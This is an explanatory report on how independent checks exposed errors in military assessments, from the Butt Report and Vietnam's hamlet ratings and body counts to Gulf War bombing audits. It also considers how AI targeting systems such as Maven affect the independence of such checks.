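# Independent checks on military assessments when AI produces the evidence

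## What independent ground truth is and who has supplied it

Military assessment is judging what an operation has achieved, such as whether the bombs hit, how many of the enemy died, or how much of a country its government controls. Commanders can seldom see these things for themselves, so they rely on indicators, which are counts or ratings that stand in for something hard to observe, such as the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress in a war. These figures reach commanders through a reporting chain, the people and systems that collect, process and pass up information.

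Some military assessments have been badly wrong, and people outside the chain that produced them have often found the errors. Testing the air forces' claims after the wars in Iraq in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999 required ground surveys, in which teams visit strike sites and record what is there. In other cases, the errors were corrected by reporters, outside auditors or an inspector general (an official who investigates and reports on the government body they work in). Armed forces now use AI systems to process much of the evidence that such people would need. This might leave them with no independent evidence to check against, or with far more than they ever had.

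### The Butt Report

A British case from 1941 illustrates most of the problem. RAF Bomber Command, the force that bombed Germany, flew mostly at night, and its crews had to find their targets in the dark with poor instruments. When they returned, they reported whether they had attacked the target, and those reports went into operational summaries. For the moonlit nights of April 1941, crews claimed that 80 percent of aircraft had attacked the primary target. Air Ministry planners were drawing up a campaign against railway yards around the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. They assumed that 66 percent of aircraft would attack, a figure somebody changed in pencil to 75, and that bombs would miss by an average of 600 yards in good moonlight. They thought these estimates were conservative. In July the Air Staff ordered the campaign.

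A few bombers also carried a camera to photograph the ground below. According to *BDA*, Ehlers's (2005) history of how the Allies measured bomb damage, Bomber Command had only 22 night cameras in January 1941, against an official allotment of 168. By the summer there were enough photographs for a test. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, already believed that the bombing was inaccurate, and he asked D. M. B. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to find out how inaccurate. In the first half of August Butt compared 633 photographs from raids in June and July with the crews' claims and the operational summaries, and he reported on 18 August.

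| Aircraft whose crews claimed an attack | Share that came within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

The test was lenient. A circle five miles in radius covers more than 75 square miles, so a crew could pass by bombing open country, and five miles is nearly fifteen times the error the planners had assumed. Ehlers gives the share of aircraft that passed as one in five when those that set out but never bombed are included.

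Bomber Command's staff objected that the photographs covered only 10 percent of the missions in those two months and that the weather had been unusually bad. Neither objection seems strong. A tenth is a decent sample unless the aircraft with cameras flew worse than the rest, and even under a full moon three in five crews were outside the circle. Butt himself listed more serious weaknesses. Nearly half of the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing, and a banking aircraft or a late flare could make the position inaccurate.

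The Germans also lit decoy fires to imitate burning targets. Ehlers, drawing on the historian Edward Westermann, notes that by November 1940 as much as 70 percent of the bombs on some missions fell on decoy sites. He concludes that British bombing was less inaccurate than Butt made it out to be. That is a fair defense of the crews' aim, but their reports were still wrong, because they recorded attacks on the target when the bombs had fallen elsewhere.

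Butt's findings were also less new than the reaction to them suggests, because Bomber Command had received similar photographic evidence more than seven months earlier. On 1 January 1941 Dewdney, an analyst of the oil targets, wrote to Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, that photographs of two heavily bombed oil plants made it evident that a large proportion of the bombs reported over the targets had fallen elsewhere. Less than two weeks later Churchill and his senior ministers and commanders confirmed oil as the top priority. Peirse did start sending larger raids in February, but the planners went on using the crews' claims. Butt's findings reached Churchill through Cherwell, who sent him a summary on 2 September. The next day Churchill told Sir Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, that Butt's paper "seems to require your most urgent attention".

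Butt had established where the aircraft were, which left open how to respond. Cherwell pressed for radio navigation aids, and in September Bomber Command acquired an Operational Research Section to study its accuracy. Portal asked for 4,000 heavy bombers and argued for attacking whole cities, which crews could find more easily than factories.

### What makes a check independent

Ground truth is what actually happened at a place, established by evidence that does not come from the system being checked. In Butt's case, the ground truth was the aircraft's position, the indicator was the crew's report, and the reporting chain ran from the navigator through the operational summary to the planners in London. An independent check is a test of an assessment by people or instruments with their own evidence, method and interests. The checker also needs access to the place or the records. Like most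 checks, Butt's was not strong on all four counts.

Butt's evidence was independent in the most important respect, because the film recorded rivers, coasts and streets whether or not the navigator knew where he was, and a crew could not make it agree with the log. But the cameras flew on Bomber Command's own aircraft, and if the command had chosen not to fit any, he would have had no photographs to examine.

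The method was also separate. Navigators worked out their position largely from speed, heading and elapsed time, and a wrong estimate of the wind put them miles off. A second navigator who repeated the sums with the same wind estimate would have got the same wrong position. These are correlated errors, which two checkers tend to make on the same items, so the second does not catch the first's mistakes. Matching a photograph to a map can also go wrong, but for different reasons.

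The case is more mixed on interests. Butt had no squadrons to defend, whereas Peirse's command depended on the belief that bombing worked. But Cherwell had made up his mind before he commissioned the study. A checker from outside the command still has interests of its own, so it helped that Bomber Command could read and dispute the findings.

Butt had the film and the summaries, but nobody on the British side could visit the targets. Allied ground-survey teams could verify damage assessments only after the armies landed in France in 1944. Until then, assessors had to rely on aerial photographs, which were much better at showing where an aircraft had been than what its bombs had done.

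### The phases of battle damage assessment

Battle damage assessment is a military's estimate of what its strikes destroyed and with what effect. US doctrine divides it into three phases. Physical damage assessment comes first, often within hours, and identifies visible damage such as a hole in a roof or a collapsed bridge span. Functional damage assessment judges whether the target can still do its job, which requires later images, intercepted signals or other intelligence. Target system assessment estimates the wider effect, such as whether an air defence network can still protect a city after losing four radars, and may take weeks.

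Analysts rely more on inference and less on direct observation with each successive phase. Ehlers records a wartime British mistake in each one. Dewdney judged the Scholven oil plant 40 percent damaged, but later photographs showed only minor damage. Interpreters took a plant's shutdown after a raid as a sign of serious damage, and the British learned only in 1942 that the Germans routinely shut plants down to inspect them and clean up spilled fuel. Even the estimate that a year of raids had cut German oil output by about 5 percent proved too high.

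The wartime interpreters were honest and improving, but they had no one inside the plant. Analysts today have far sharper images and the same trouble judging whether a site still functions, because a bunker with a hole in its roof may be empty or still in use two floors down.

### Collection, after-action record and audit

An error of this kind can be found at three stages. During collection, someone may notice that the sensor or observer is wrong. Later, someone reading the after-action record, which is the logs, video, reports and reviews kept after an operation, may see that two entries conflict. Finally, an auditor who had no part in the operation may find the error by going back over the record, as Butt did. In the US military, one piece of software is now used at all three stages.

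That software is the Maven Smart System, which US commands use to combine intelligence, choose targets and follow operations. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Users see the combined data on a single map, where they can pick a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch its effects.

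Part of the software runs on large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can write, summarize and answer questions. Anthropic's Claude was the first one used in Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, which obliges the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that all US combatant commands use Maven and that NATO bought a version in 2025. How US forces have used Maven in the war with Iran is only partly public.

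During collection, computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and box anything that looks like a target, and a person confirms or rejects each label. For the after-action record, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists post-strike assessments among the tasks of Maven's tools, though the degree of automation varies by task. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that the software can review damage assessment reports and generate further output from them. There is less evidence about audits. Maven's language-model tools already work on documents that users upload. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described plans to add readiness, supply-chain and budget data, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, and an auditor would ask for such records.

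### One family of systems at every stage

Suppose a computer-vision model labels a warehouse as a missile store, and an officer with only a minute to review the label agrees. After the strike, an analyst assesses the damage on the same screen, where the label still appears, and records that a missile store was destroyed. Months later a reviewer asks a language model to summarize the file, and an auditor searches it with another tool from the same supplier. All four people started from the first label. If one family of systems is used for collection, records and audit, what evidence is left that could contradict it?

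In 1941 the independent evidence was a roll of film that the navigator had not captioned. The older US arrangement also provided some independent checks, mostly by accident. Before Maven, CSIS reports, analysts consulted several disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data. Nobody would want to return to that, but systems that do not share data can produce conflicting results, which give analysts a reason to look again. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" such systems.

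There are also fewer people in a position to notice errors. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the most striking public measure of what Maven adds, but it measures efficiency. CSIS also says the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the claim is hard to assess because CSIS cites no error rates.

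How correlated the errors are depends on details that outsiders mostly cannot see. "One family" may include several models. Palantir has described feeding detections from another company's AI into Maven, and the Pentagon, which relied on a single supplier of language models, says it will not do so again. Models from different makers may well fail on different items, but they would still use the same feeds, and a wrong coordinate in a shared database would affect all of them.

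### The case that AI will expose more errors

Many people who work on these systems would say that AI makes independent checks easier rather than endangering them, and there is considerable historical evidence for this view. Most past errors lasted because nobody had examined the evidence. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went entirely unreviewed. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. An independent checker with the right to see every frame could not have reviewed them all. Software that can search the footage for people, vehicles or fresh craters makes that right usable.

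Butt had photographs from only a tenth of the missions over two months, and only because cameras had become less scarce. A modern force records many of its strikes from several angles, and software could in principle compare claims with images for every recorded strike, every night, without a suspicious adviser having to ask. Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. Commercial satellites add evidence from outside the military, which newspapers and researchers can buy when the companies are willing to sell.

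AI also makes it easier to recheck old conclusions. When British interpreters realized in 1941 how widely the Germans were using decoys, a section of eight people searched every photograph on file for them. The work led to better tactics and let the command brief crews on where the decoys were. Few staffs can spare eight experts for this during a war. With a new detection model, the search might take a day and could be repeated whenever somebody learned of a new trick. A program that followed the same oil plants week after week might also have shown well before 1942 that lightly damaged plants shut down after raids and soon restarted.

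This argument is strong on coverage, the main weakness of the older checks, but weaker on independence. The eight interpreters knew something that their colleagues had not known when they first read the photographs. If the Pentagon reran its archive through the model that first labelled it, the model would probably miss the same decoys. A different model might find them, and so might an inspector general or a newspaper with its own analysts, if they had the same images. Much therefore depends on who can get the raw images, without the labels, and whether they can get them during the operation.

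## Vietnam: computerized hamlet ratings and body counts

By 1967 the US headquarters in Saigon was using a computer for part of its assessment of the war. Unlike Maven's image models, it worked only from human reports, combining letter grades that American officers sent in from the countryside into a monthly estimate of how much of South Vietnam the government held. Commanders also tracked the body count, a running total of enemy dead. Outsiders tested the grades within a year, but the military's own estimate of civilian deaths in one of the largest body-count operations stayed out of public view for more than thirty years.

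### How a hamlet got its grade

South Vietnam's government and its American allies were fighting the Viet Cong, a communist-led guerrilla movement, for control of the villages. This effort, which the Americans called pacification, had no front line to map, so in January 1967, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, the US mission in Saigon introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. It graded hamlets, the small settlements that make up Vietnamese villages. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) ASCII Rendered Files*, a US National Archives guide to the surviving data, lists 154,868 records for 1967, or roughly 13,000 a month.

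Every month, district advisers, the American officers posted alongside Vietnamese district chiefs, graded every hamlet in their districts on eighteen indicators. Nine covered security, meaning the activities of guerrilla fighters and political agents in the hamlet and how well it could defend itself. The other nine covered development, meaning local government, health, schools, welfare and the economy. For each indicator, a worksheet described five stages, from E at the bottom to A at the top, and the adviser picked the closest description. He also filled in a list of problem areas, such as guerrilla taxes or misconduct by friendly troops, and marked how confident he was. Guerrilla-controlled hamlets went into a separate category, VC.

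Staff at the provincial headquarters looked over the forms and sent them to Saigon. There the computer combined the eighteen grades into one letter for each hamlet and added up the population for each letter. Headquarters described people in A, B and C hamlets as "relatively secure", and officials quoted their share of the population as the national figure.

A single letter grade can obscure poor security. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with Bs on its nine security indicators and Ds on its nine development indicators averages 3, or a C. A hamlet with the opposite grades, with a good school and a working clinic but guerrillas in the lanes every night, could also get a C, and both would count as relatively secure.

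### The test of 1967

In June 1967 the US military command in Vietnam, known as MACV, decided that the Hamlet Evaluation System was ready for a field test and that the people who ran it should not do the testing. An Army evaluation unit organized the work and hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company from Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported the results in May 1968.

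Fieldwork began in August. Teams of one civilian analyst and one Special Forces officer visited 40 districts, 18 percent of those with advisers, and questioned the advisers under a promise of anonymity. Students from Saigon went separately to 28 of the same districts and interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups coordinated only in Saigon, so local people had no reason to connect them. The students received only safety briefings about the places they visited.

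The analysts then used each interview to grade the hamlet on the system's own scale. This gave them three sets of grades to compare with the adviser's: one based on the villagers' answers, one on the hamlet chief's, and one on their own judgment after reading both. They measured agreement with the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of grades rise and fall together exactly and 0 when one doesn't help predict the other.

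| Grades compared with the advisers' | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| From villagers' answers | 0.07 | too little information | too little information |
| From hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' own judgment | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The villagers' grades had almost no relation to the advisers'. Pool and colleagues found that the two were within one letter of each other in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but assigning the same mix of letters at random would have produced 66.8 percent, because most hamlets were graded B or C. The advisers did much better on security, so the researchers judged the system reasonably reliable for following security trends, but they advised against relying on single indicators in single hamlets.

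The figures are partly unfair to the advisers. Some of the disagreement was the testers' own error, because grades based on a handful of interviews are also erratic, a limitation noted in the study. The sample contained only one A hamlet and none from the two worst categories, E and VC, because the students could not safely go there. A test confined to the middle of a scale usually shows weaker agreement than one that includes the extremes. The lack of E and VC hamlets also meant that nobody checked the grades where the government's hold was weakest.

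The figures also overstate the advisers' accuracy. The advisers agreed best overall with the hamlet chiefs, who were among their sources. Three-quarters of the 40 advisers named the district chief as a source, and 45 percent named village and hamlet chiefs. In 70 percent of districts the adviser said his only sources besides his own observation were Vietnamese. A chief who told the adviser in July that the guerrillas had gone would probably tell a student the same in August, and the two grades would then match whether or not it was true. The analysts' own grades also drew on those interviews with chiefs. Butt had avoided such correlated errors in 1941 by using film.

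The villagers' answers agreed least with the advisers'. The correlation was highest for Viet Cong military incidents (0.38), which people in a small place notice, and was 0.00 for how well the government managed the hamlet.

Pool and colleagues acknowledged that this could prove little. They had tested reliability (whether different observers give the same answer) but not validity (whether the answer is right), because they had no independent standard for how pacified a hamlet really was. In this report's terms, they had a separate method and separate witnesses, but no ground truth.

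### Which advisers were too optimistic

When the advisers and analysts differed, the advisers usually graded higher. Their average grade was more than one letter above the analysts' in seven of the 28 districts and more than one letter below in one.

All nine advisers who had an American civilian adviser in their district agreed with the analysts, compared with 11 of the 19 who had none. Of the advisers who knew some Vietnamese, 14 of 16 agreed, compared with 6 of 12 of those who knew none. Agreement was also better among advisers who had fewer hamlets to grade and who visited more of them. Advisers spent from 45 minutes to 40 hours on the monthly form, with an average of 12.3 hours. At that average, an adviser with sixty hamlets would have had about twelve minutes to give each hamlet its eighteen grades.

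These groups are small, and the paper did not assume that the optimists were wrong. Advisers who used more kinds of sources tended to be more optimistic, as did those who had been in the district longer, so some of them may have known more than a student could learn in a day.

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were inflating grades to please their superiors. Only one of the forty said he considered how the officer who rated him would receive his grades. Two said the Vietnamese district chief had pressed them over particular hamlets, without success. This evidence is weaker than the interviews with villagers, because people who shade their reports seldom volunteer it, even anonymously. But the finding is plausible for 1967, when few senior officers paid the system much attention. Pool and colleagues warned that if higher headquarters put more weight on the report, advisers might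 take that as a call to show progress. They asked MACV to reward candor and accuracy when it rated its advisers.

The Army restricted the study to official use and cleared it for public release only in October 1973, after US forces had left Vietnam.

### A trend measure used as a score

Pool and colleagues made the best defense of the system, which is that consistently biased grades can still show trends. If advisers are always half a grade too generous, the level is wrong but the month-to-month change is still right. This argument would justify using the grades to see whether a province was getting safer, but not to state the exact percentage of the country that was secure.

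The argument holds only if the generosity of the grading stayed constant, and Pool and colleagues' own data give reasons to doubt that it did. Eighteen of the forty advisers had been in their districts for three months or less, and half of those sampled changed some of their predecessor's grades in their first month. MACV revised the system in May 1967, and in June between 68 and 91 percent of the advisers changed grades. In most regions the figure then fell to between 17 and 55 percent. Some of the movement in the national percentage therefore came from new officers and new wording rather than from changes in the hamlets. Pool and colleagues suggested that an adviser who had merely changed his mind should put an asterisk beside the new grade, so that headquarters could distinguish it from a real change in the hamlet.

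Under the 1970 revision, HES/70, the adviser no longer chose the letter grades. He answered factual questions about the hamlet, and the computer worked out the grade. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a collection of the system's manuals, lists programs named "Bayesian Score" and "Bayesian Merge". Bayesian scoring treats each answer as evidence for some grades and against others. In an invented example, the program starts by treating B and D as equally likely, and the hamlet chief sleeps at home in 80 percent of B hamlets but only 20 percent of D hamlets. If the adviser reports that the chief sleeps at home, B becomes four times as likely as D, a probability of 80 percent. If the next answer is twice as common in D hamlets as in B hamlets, the odds fall to two to one, or 67 percent. The program processes the remaining answers in the same way.

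The revision made it harder for an adviser to steer a grade, which was an improvement. But the same officer still supplied the percentages, relying largely on the same Vietnamese sources, so the revision added no new evidence. It also interrupted the trend that was supposed to be the system's strength. The archived file in the old format has about half as many records for 1969 as for 1968, and the new format seems to begin in July 1969, so any trend from 1967 to 1971 spans a change of method.

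Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), which introduces the RAND analyst Ben Connable's book of that name, summarizes his complaint that assessment in counterinsurgency wars relies too heavily on aggregated numbers. The hamlet percentage is a clear example. Indicators were combined into a grade for each hamlet, then hamlet grades into a national figure, and each step discarded the reasons for a grade. However, another article in Small Wars Journal compares the hamlet system with the assessments that US and allied forces later used in Afghanistan, and suggests it as a possible way to fill a gap in US doctrine.

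It is less clear whom the system misled, though in 1967 it can hardly have been commanders in the field. Pool and colleagues found that officers at three of the four regional headquarters made little use of the report. A major or captain was usually responsible for knowing it, and he mostly used it to prepare briefings. Some officers there distrusted the ratings or disliked anything that came out of a machine. District advisers used the report as a reference file, since they had supplied the information themselves. So the people closest to the hamlets relied on the grades least, and the percentage mattered most to distant readers who had little else to compare it with. Those readers could reasonably have taken it as a rough guide to security over a few months. But there was almost no support for using it to measure whether villagers were coming over to the government, because the advisers'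 grades had little to do with what villagers said.

### The body count

The Viet Cong generally struck from ambush and withdrew, so captured ground meant little. US commanders hoped instead to kill fighters faster than the enemy could replace them, and they judged their progress by the number of dead. The journalist Nick Turse writes in *Was My Lai just one of many massacres in Vietnam War?* that the units supplying these counts competed for the highest tally, displayed the results on "kill boards" and won days off or extra beer, while their commanders stood to gain quick promotion.

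Accounts differ on how far the body count deceived the top command. According to an article in War on the Rocks, which draws on the historian Gregory Daddis, General William Westmoreland, who led US forces in Vietnam until 1968, knew the measure's limits and used many others. The article places the worst inaccuracies in the field. A HistoryNet review of one of Daddis's books stresses that the Army tended to measure whatever was easy to measure, including artillery shells fired and ambushes set, and never found an effective gauge of progress. Both accounts can be true, because a headquarters can have dozens of indicators and still depend on the same units for all of them.

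The body count was a poor guide to action even if the national total was about right. The total may have been close because many communist soldiers died where no American or South Vietnamese unit could count them, and these missing dead may have roughly balanced the invented ones. But the two errors do not cancel out in a particular district, and a total that is about right can still include many farmers counted as soldiers.

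Many of the Army's own generals did not believe the figures. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who had become a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held senior posts in Vietnam. About two-thirds replied, and 61 percent of those said that the body count was often inflated, as he reported in *The War Managers* (1977). Hindsight probably influenced some answers, since the Americans had withdrawn and the war had gone badly, and the generals who did not reply may have held different views. Still, the respondents had received the figures or passed them up themselves, though by the time they answered the survey it was too late to correct anything.

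### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division conducted an offensive called Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded rice-growing region in southern Vietnam. *A My Lai a Month* (Turse, 2008) gives the official results as 10,899 enemy dead, 267 Americans dead and 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 enemy dead. The title refers to the village of My Lai, where US soldiers murdered more than 500 civilians in March 1968.

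The division itself reported both the bodies and the weapons, but weapons were harder to invent because a unit that claimed a rifle had to hand it in, while a crew could report a kill from the air. William Taylor, then a major, recalled flying with Colonel Ira Hunt, a senior officer of the division, when the door gunner opened fire on people in a rice paddy. Hunt reported two dead Viet Cong. When Taylor asked how he knew, Hunt said they were wearing black pajamas, which Taylor had thought field workers wore. Hunt told Turse and another reporter in 2006 that he could not believe soldiers would shoot innocent civilians to raise a count.

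In May 1970 a soldier who had served in the operation wrote to Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, signing himself "Concerned Sergeant". He described commanders who pressed constantly for bodies, helicopter crews who hovered over farmers until they ran and then shot them, and artillery fired into villages. He estimated that a brigade was reporting 1,200 to 1,500 kills a month, and wrote that if only a tenth of those were wrongful, that was a My Lai every month. He also wrote that his unit accounted for missing weapons by reporting that they had been destroyed or had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty.

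The Army's acting general counsel took the letter seriously and asked a respected Vietnam veteran to review it. The reviewer concluded that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every casualty as an enemy, would be practically irresistible. The Army Secretary discussed the matter with the commander in Vietnam, but nobody opened an investigation. In August 1971 the Army's criminal investigators began trying to identify the writer. According to a memo, the purpose was to keep his complaints from a congressman who was holding hearings on war crimes. The investigators tentatively identified a man in September, and Army officials ended the inquiry at a meeting late that month. Turse found no record that anyone ever contacted him.

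The people who could have checked the count were not independent of it. Until a few months before the operation began, Westmoreland had led the US forces that kept the count. In 1971 Hunt, whom the sergeant accused by name, was leading the Army's investigation of the officer whose brigade had carried out the My Lai massacre.

### Evidence from outside the count

Alex Shimkin, a part-time reporter for *Newsweek* who spoke fluent Vietnamese, noticed the same ratio in 1971 while reading documents that MACV had issued. He knew nothing about the sergeant. He and his bureau chief, Kevin Buckley, asked MACV for an explanation. The command confirmed the ratio and agreed that helicopters had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties, many of them at night. It said that many of the dead had been unarmed guerrillas and that it could not substantiate the claim about civilians.

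MACV's reports listed the dead as enemies, so nothing in them could show otherwise. The reporters went to the delta. At the provincial hospital in Ben Tre, they found that staff had treated 1,882 civilians for war injuries during the operation and that US firepower had caused 76 percent of the wounds. They talked to survivors in the villages, and a former Viet Cong medic told them that a guerrilla doctor's hospital had cared for at least a thousand people from four villages in early 1969. One American official estimated that as many as 5,000 civilians had died.

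Each piece of evidence had limits. The hospital treated the wounded from one small part of the delta, its evidence did not cover people who died at home, and the official's figure was an estimate. But the hospital staff, the villagers and the medic took no part in the body count, and their accounts agreed with those of a sergeant the reporters had never heard of.

*Newsweek* held the story for months. Its editors thought another article on civilian deaths would be a gratuitous attack on the Nixon administration, and in June 1972 they ran 1,800 of the original 4,700 words, leaving out much of the testimony and the name of the division's commander. Although the reporters were independent of the Army, their editors' political concerns limited what was published, and the article drew little attention.

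The Army's inspector general also examined the operation in secret. According to Turse, the military estimated that US forces had killed as many as 7,000 civilians. That upper estimate is nearly two-thirds of the claimed enemy dead, but subtracting it from the claim would not give the number of enemy killed, because nobody knows how many of the civilians were included in the body count. The report remained classified for decades. Turse, who came upon the military's war-crimes files at the National Archives in 2001, later found the report there, more than thirty years after the operation ended.

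MACV could have found some of this in its own records. It had each division's counts of bodies and captured weapons, and David Hackworth, who commanded a battalion in the Ninth, later wrote that the division captured fewer weapons per reported kill than any other in Vietnam. Even a 1969 computer could have found that disparity, and an AI system that routinely compared such figures would find it within days. This would have been very useful to anyone inclined to ask questions in the spring of 1969. But software working only from MACV's reports could not have determined whether the command's explanation or the reporters' was right. That would have required the hospital's records or the villagers' accounts, and neither was in the reporting chain.

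## Iraq 1991 and Kosovo 1999: bombing claims checked on the ground

Tanks should be easier to count than bodies, because they are easy to recognize up close and hard to move once burnt out. After the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999, investigators visited places that US and allied aircraft had bombed and compared what they found with what the air forces had claimed. Most of the claims were revised downward. In Kosovo, investigators found so few wrecks that officers and reporters were still arguing a year later about whether the bombs had hit the missing tanks at all.

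### Armor and missile launchers in the desert

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. A US-led coalition began bombing Iraq and its army on 17 January 1991, then attacked on the ground 38 days later and won in 100 hours. The plan called for aircraft to destroy at least half of the Iraqi armor and artillery around Kuwait before the ground attack, so the timing of the attack depended partly on the count of wrecked tanks.

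Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, based its damage estimates on pilots' reports, cockpit video and reconnaissance images. When the video was inconclusive, Air Force analysts credited A-10 pilots with one tank for every three claimed and F-111F crews with one for every two. Even so, Central Command's totals were much higher than the CIA could confirm from its own images, and around the second week of February this gap became the war's main dispute over damage assessment.

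Neither the images nor the infrared video was reliable. A tank that blew up could leave pieces so small and scattered that image analysts missed the kill. Infrared video led people to overcount kills, because the picture flared when the bomb went off and viewers could not always tell a hit from a near miss or a tank from a truck.

In August 1991 Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force, commissioned a study of the whole air campaign under an outside director, Eliot Cohen, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The civilians and officers who wrote the resulting *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) for the U.S. Air Force had the services' strike records and could question the planners and crews. They did not have Iraqi records, whereas the Americans who had studied the wartime bombing of Germany after 1945 had captured German files.

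The Air Force was studying its own performance, but the study's findings on tanks went against the wartime claims. Crews and planners had concluded from the video that most of the laser-guided bombs aimed at dug-in vehicles had destroyed them. In 1992 a CIA analyst searched images of three divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, for craters that such bombs had probably made. Only 35 to 45 percent of the craters matched a destroyed or immobilized vehicle. Those figures exclude the 15 to 20 percent of bombs that went wide, so roughly one bomb in three destroyed or immobilized a vehicle. Cohen's staff still saw this as a considerable achievement, since hardly anyone before the war had thought aircraft could destroy individual tanks this way.

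The other large check came from Congress. From July 1992 to December 1995, its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the air campaign. According to GAO's public summary, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), the auditors interviewed more than 100 pilots and joined two databases: the list of strikes that Cohen's staff had compiled and the wartime damage reports of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service. Their evidence therefore came mostly from the military, but their method and interests were separate.

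The fuller version, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), also compares two postwar studies of Iraqi armor. The CIA used aerial photographs of 12 divisions and credited aircraft with every tank that never moved from its position to the ground fighting. This gave aircraft credit for 1,135 of 2,665 tanks (43 percent) and 827 of 2,624 armored personnel carriers (32 percent). The method overstated the effect of the bombing, because some of those tanks had broken down or lost their crews. Even so, the share in the three heavy Republican Guard divisions was only 13, 23 and 30 percent.

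The Army's technical intelligence center examined 163 tanks that the Iraqis had left behind. Seventy-eight had no combat damage; their crews had abandoned them intact or blown them up. The other 85 had taken 145 hits, of which 28 came from the air. The sample included only tanks that the examiners could find and reach, and the ground war had passed over them, so the result doesn't measure the air forces' share of all Iraqi losses. But the auditors concluded from the two studies together that aircraft had destroyed or disabled less than half of the Iraqi armor around Kuwait.

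The result for missile launchers was worse. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, which could move miles away within minutes. Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. Controllers sent F-15s to an area where a missile had just been launched 42 times, and the crews found something to attack only eight times. GAO, Cohen's staff and the Pentagon all concluded that there was no confirmed kill of a mobile launcher during the war. UN weapons inspectors who later worked in Iraq found no hard evidence of one either. They told Air Force Magazine, for *Scud War, Round Three*, that many of the supposed launchers were fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

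The Pentagon and Cohen's staff argued that the hunt had at least kept the launch crews in hiding. Launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day, then rose to three a day in the last week. But the auditors found no consistent relation between the number of launches on a given day and the number of aircraft searching. Nobody has good evidence of a deterrent effect, though one is still possible, since crews may have hidden from the threat of patrols regardless of how many aircraft were flying.

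### Shelters and power stations

Analysts both underestimated and overestimated damage to concrete aircraft shelters, because the physical damage visible from above did not always match the functional damage. A bomb built to pierce concrete could destroy everything inside and leave only a small, neat hole, which image analysts tended to report as slight or moderate damage. At Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, two bombs hit a shelter well off center and failed to get through. Such hits could look devastating from above, and it took a visit after the war to find that the interior had no apparent damage.

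Some weapons left no damage to photograph. An international study team that visited Iraq about six months after the Gulf War learned that metallic threads had short-circuited a power station in south Baghdad on the first day of the fighting. During the war, American analysts had little to go on except that Iraqi cities were dark. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, this uncertainty was part of the reason aircraft also hit many power stations with high explosive, since rubble was direct confirmation. If that is right, the weak assessment led to extra damage on the ground as well as a distorted figure.

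### The F-117's hit rate

The performance of the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1991 influenced what the Pentagon bought afterwards. The Pentagon told Congress in 1992 that F-117s had dropped 2,040 bombs and hit with 1,634 of them, a rate of 80 percent. The figures were based on a database kept by the 37th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew the aircraft. After each night's missions, the wing's analysts watched the video and recorded every bomb as a hit or a miss.

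GAO obtained the database and found that 535 of the 1,677 recorded hits either had no supporting video or conflicted with other data in the same file.

| Problem with the recorded hit | Number |
|---|---|
| Analysts had also entered a distance by which the bomb missed | 360 |
| No video | 96 |
| Faulty video, or no impact on the tape | 69 |
| Remarks that contradicted a hit, such as "Dud wpn" | 49 |
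| Hits with at least one of these problems | 535 |

The wing had changed its definition of a hit. In peacetime training, it counted a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aim point as a gross error, and a drop without video as a miss. In the war, officers counted a hit whenever they concluded that the bomb had probably hurt the enemy, even if it had struck the bunker next to the intended one. Meanwhile, the Air Force told the public that the standard was stricter than usual, and that a bomb that hit the building but not the assigned vent or door was recorded as a miss.

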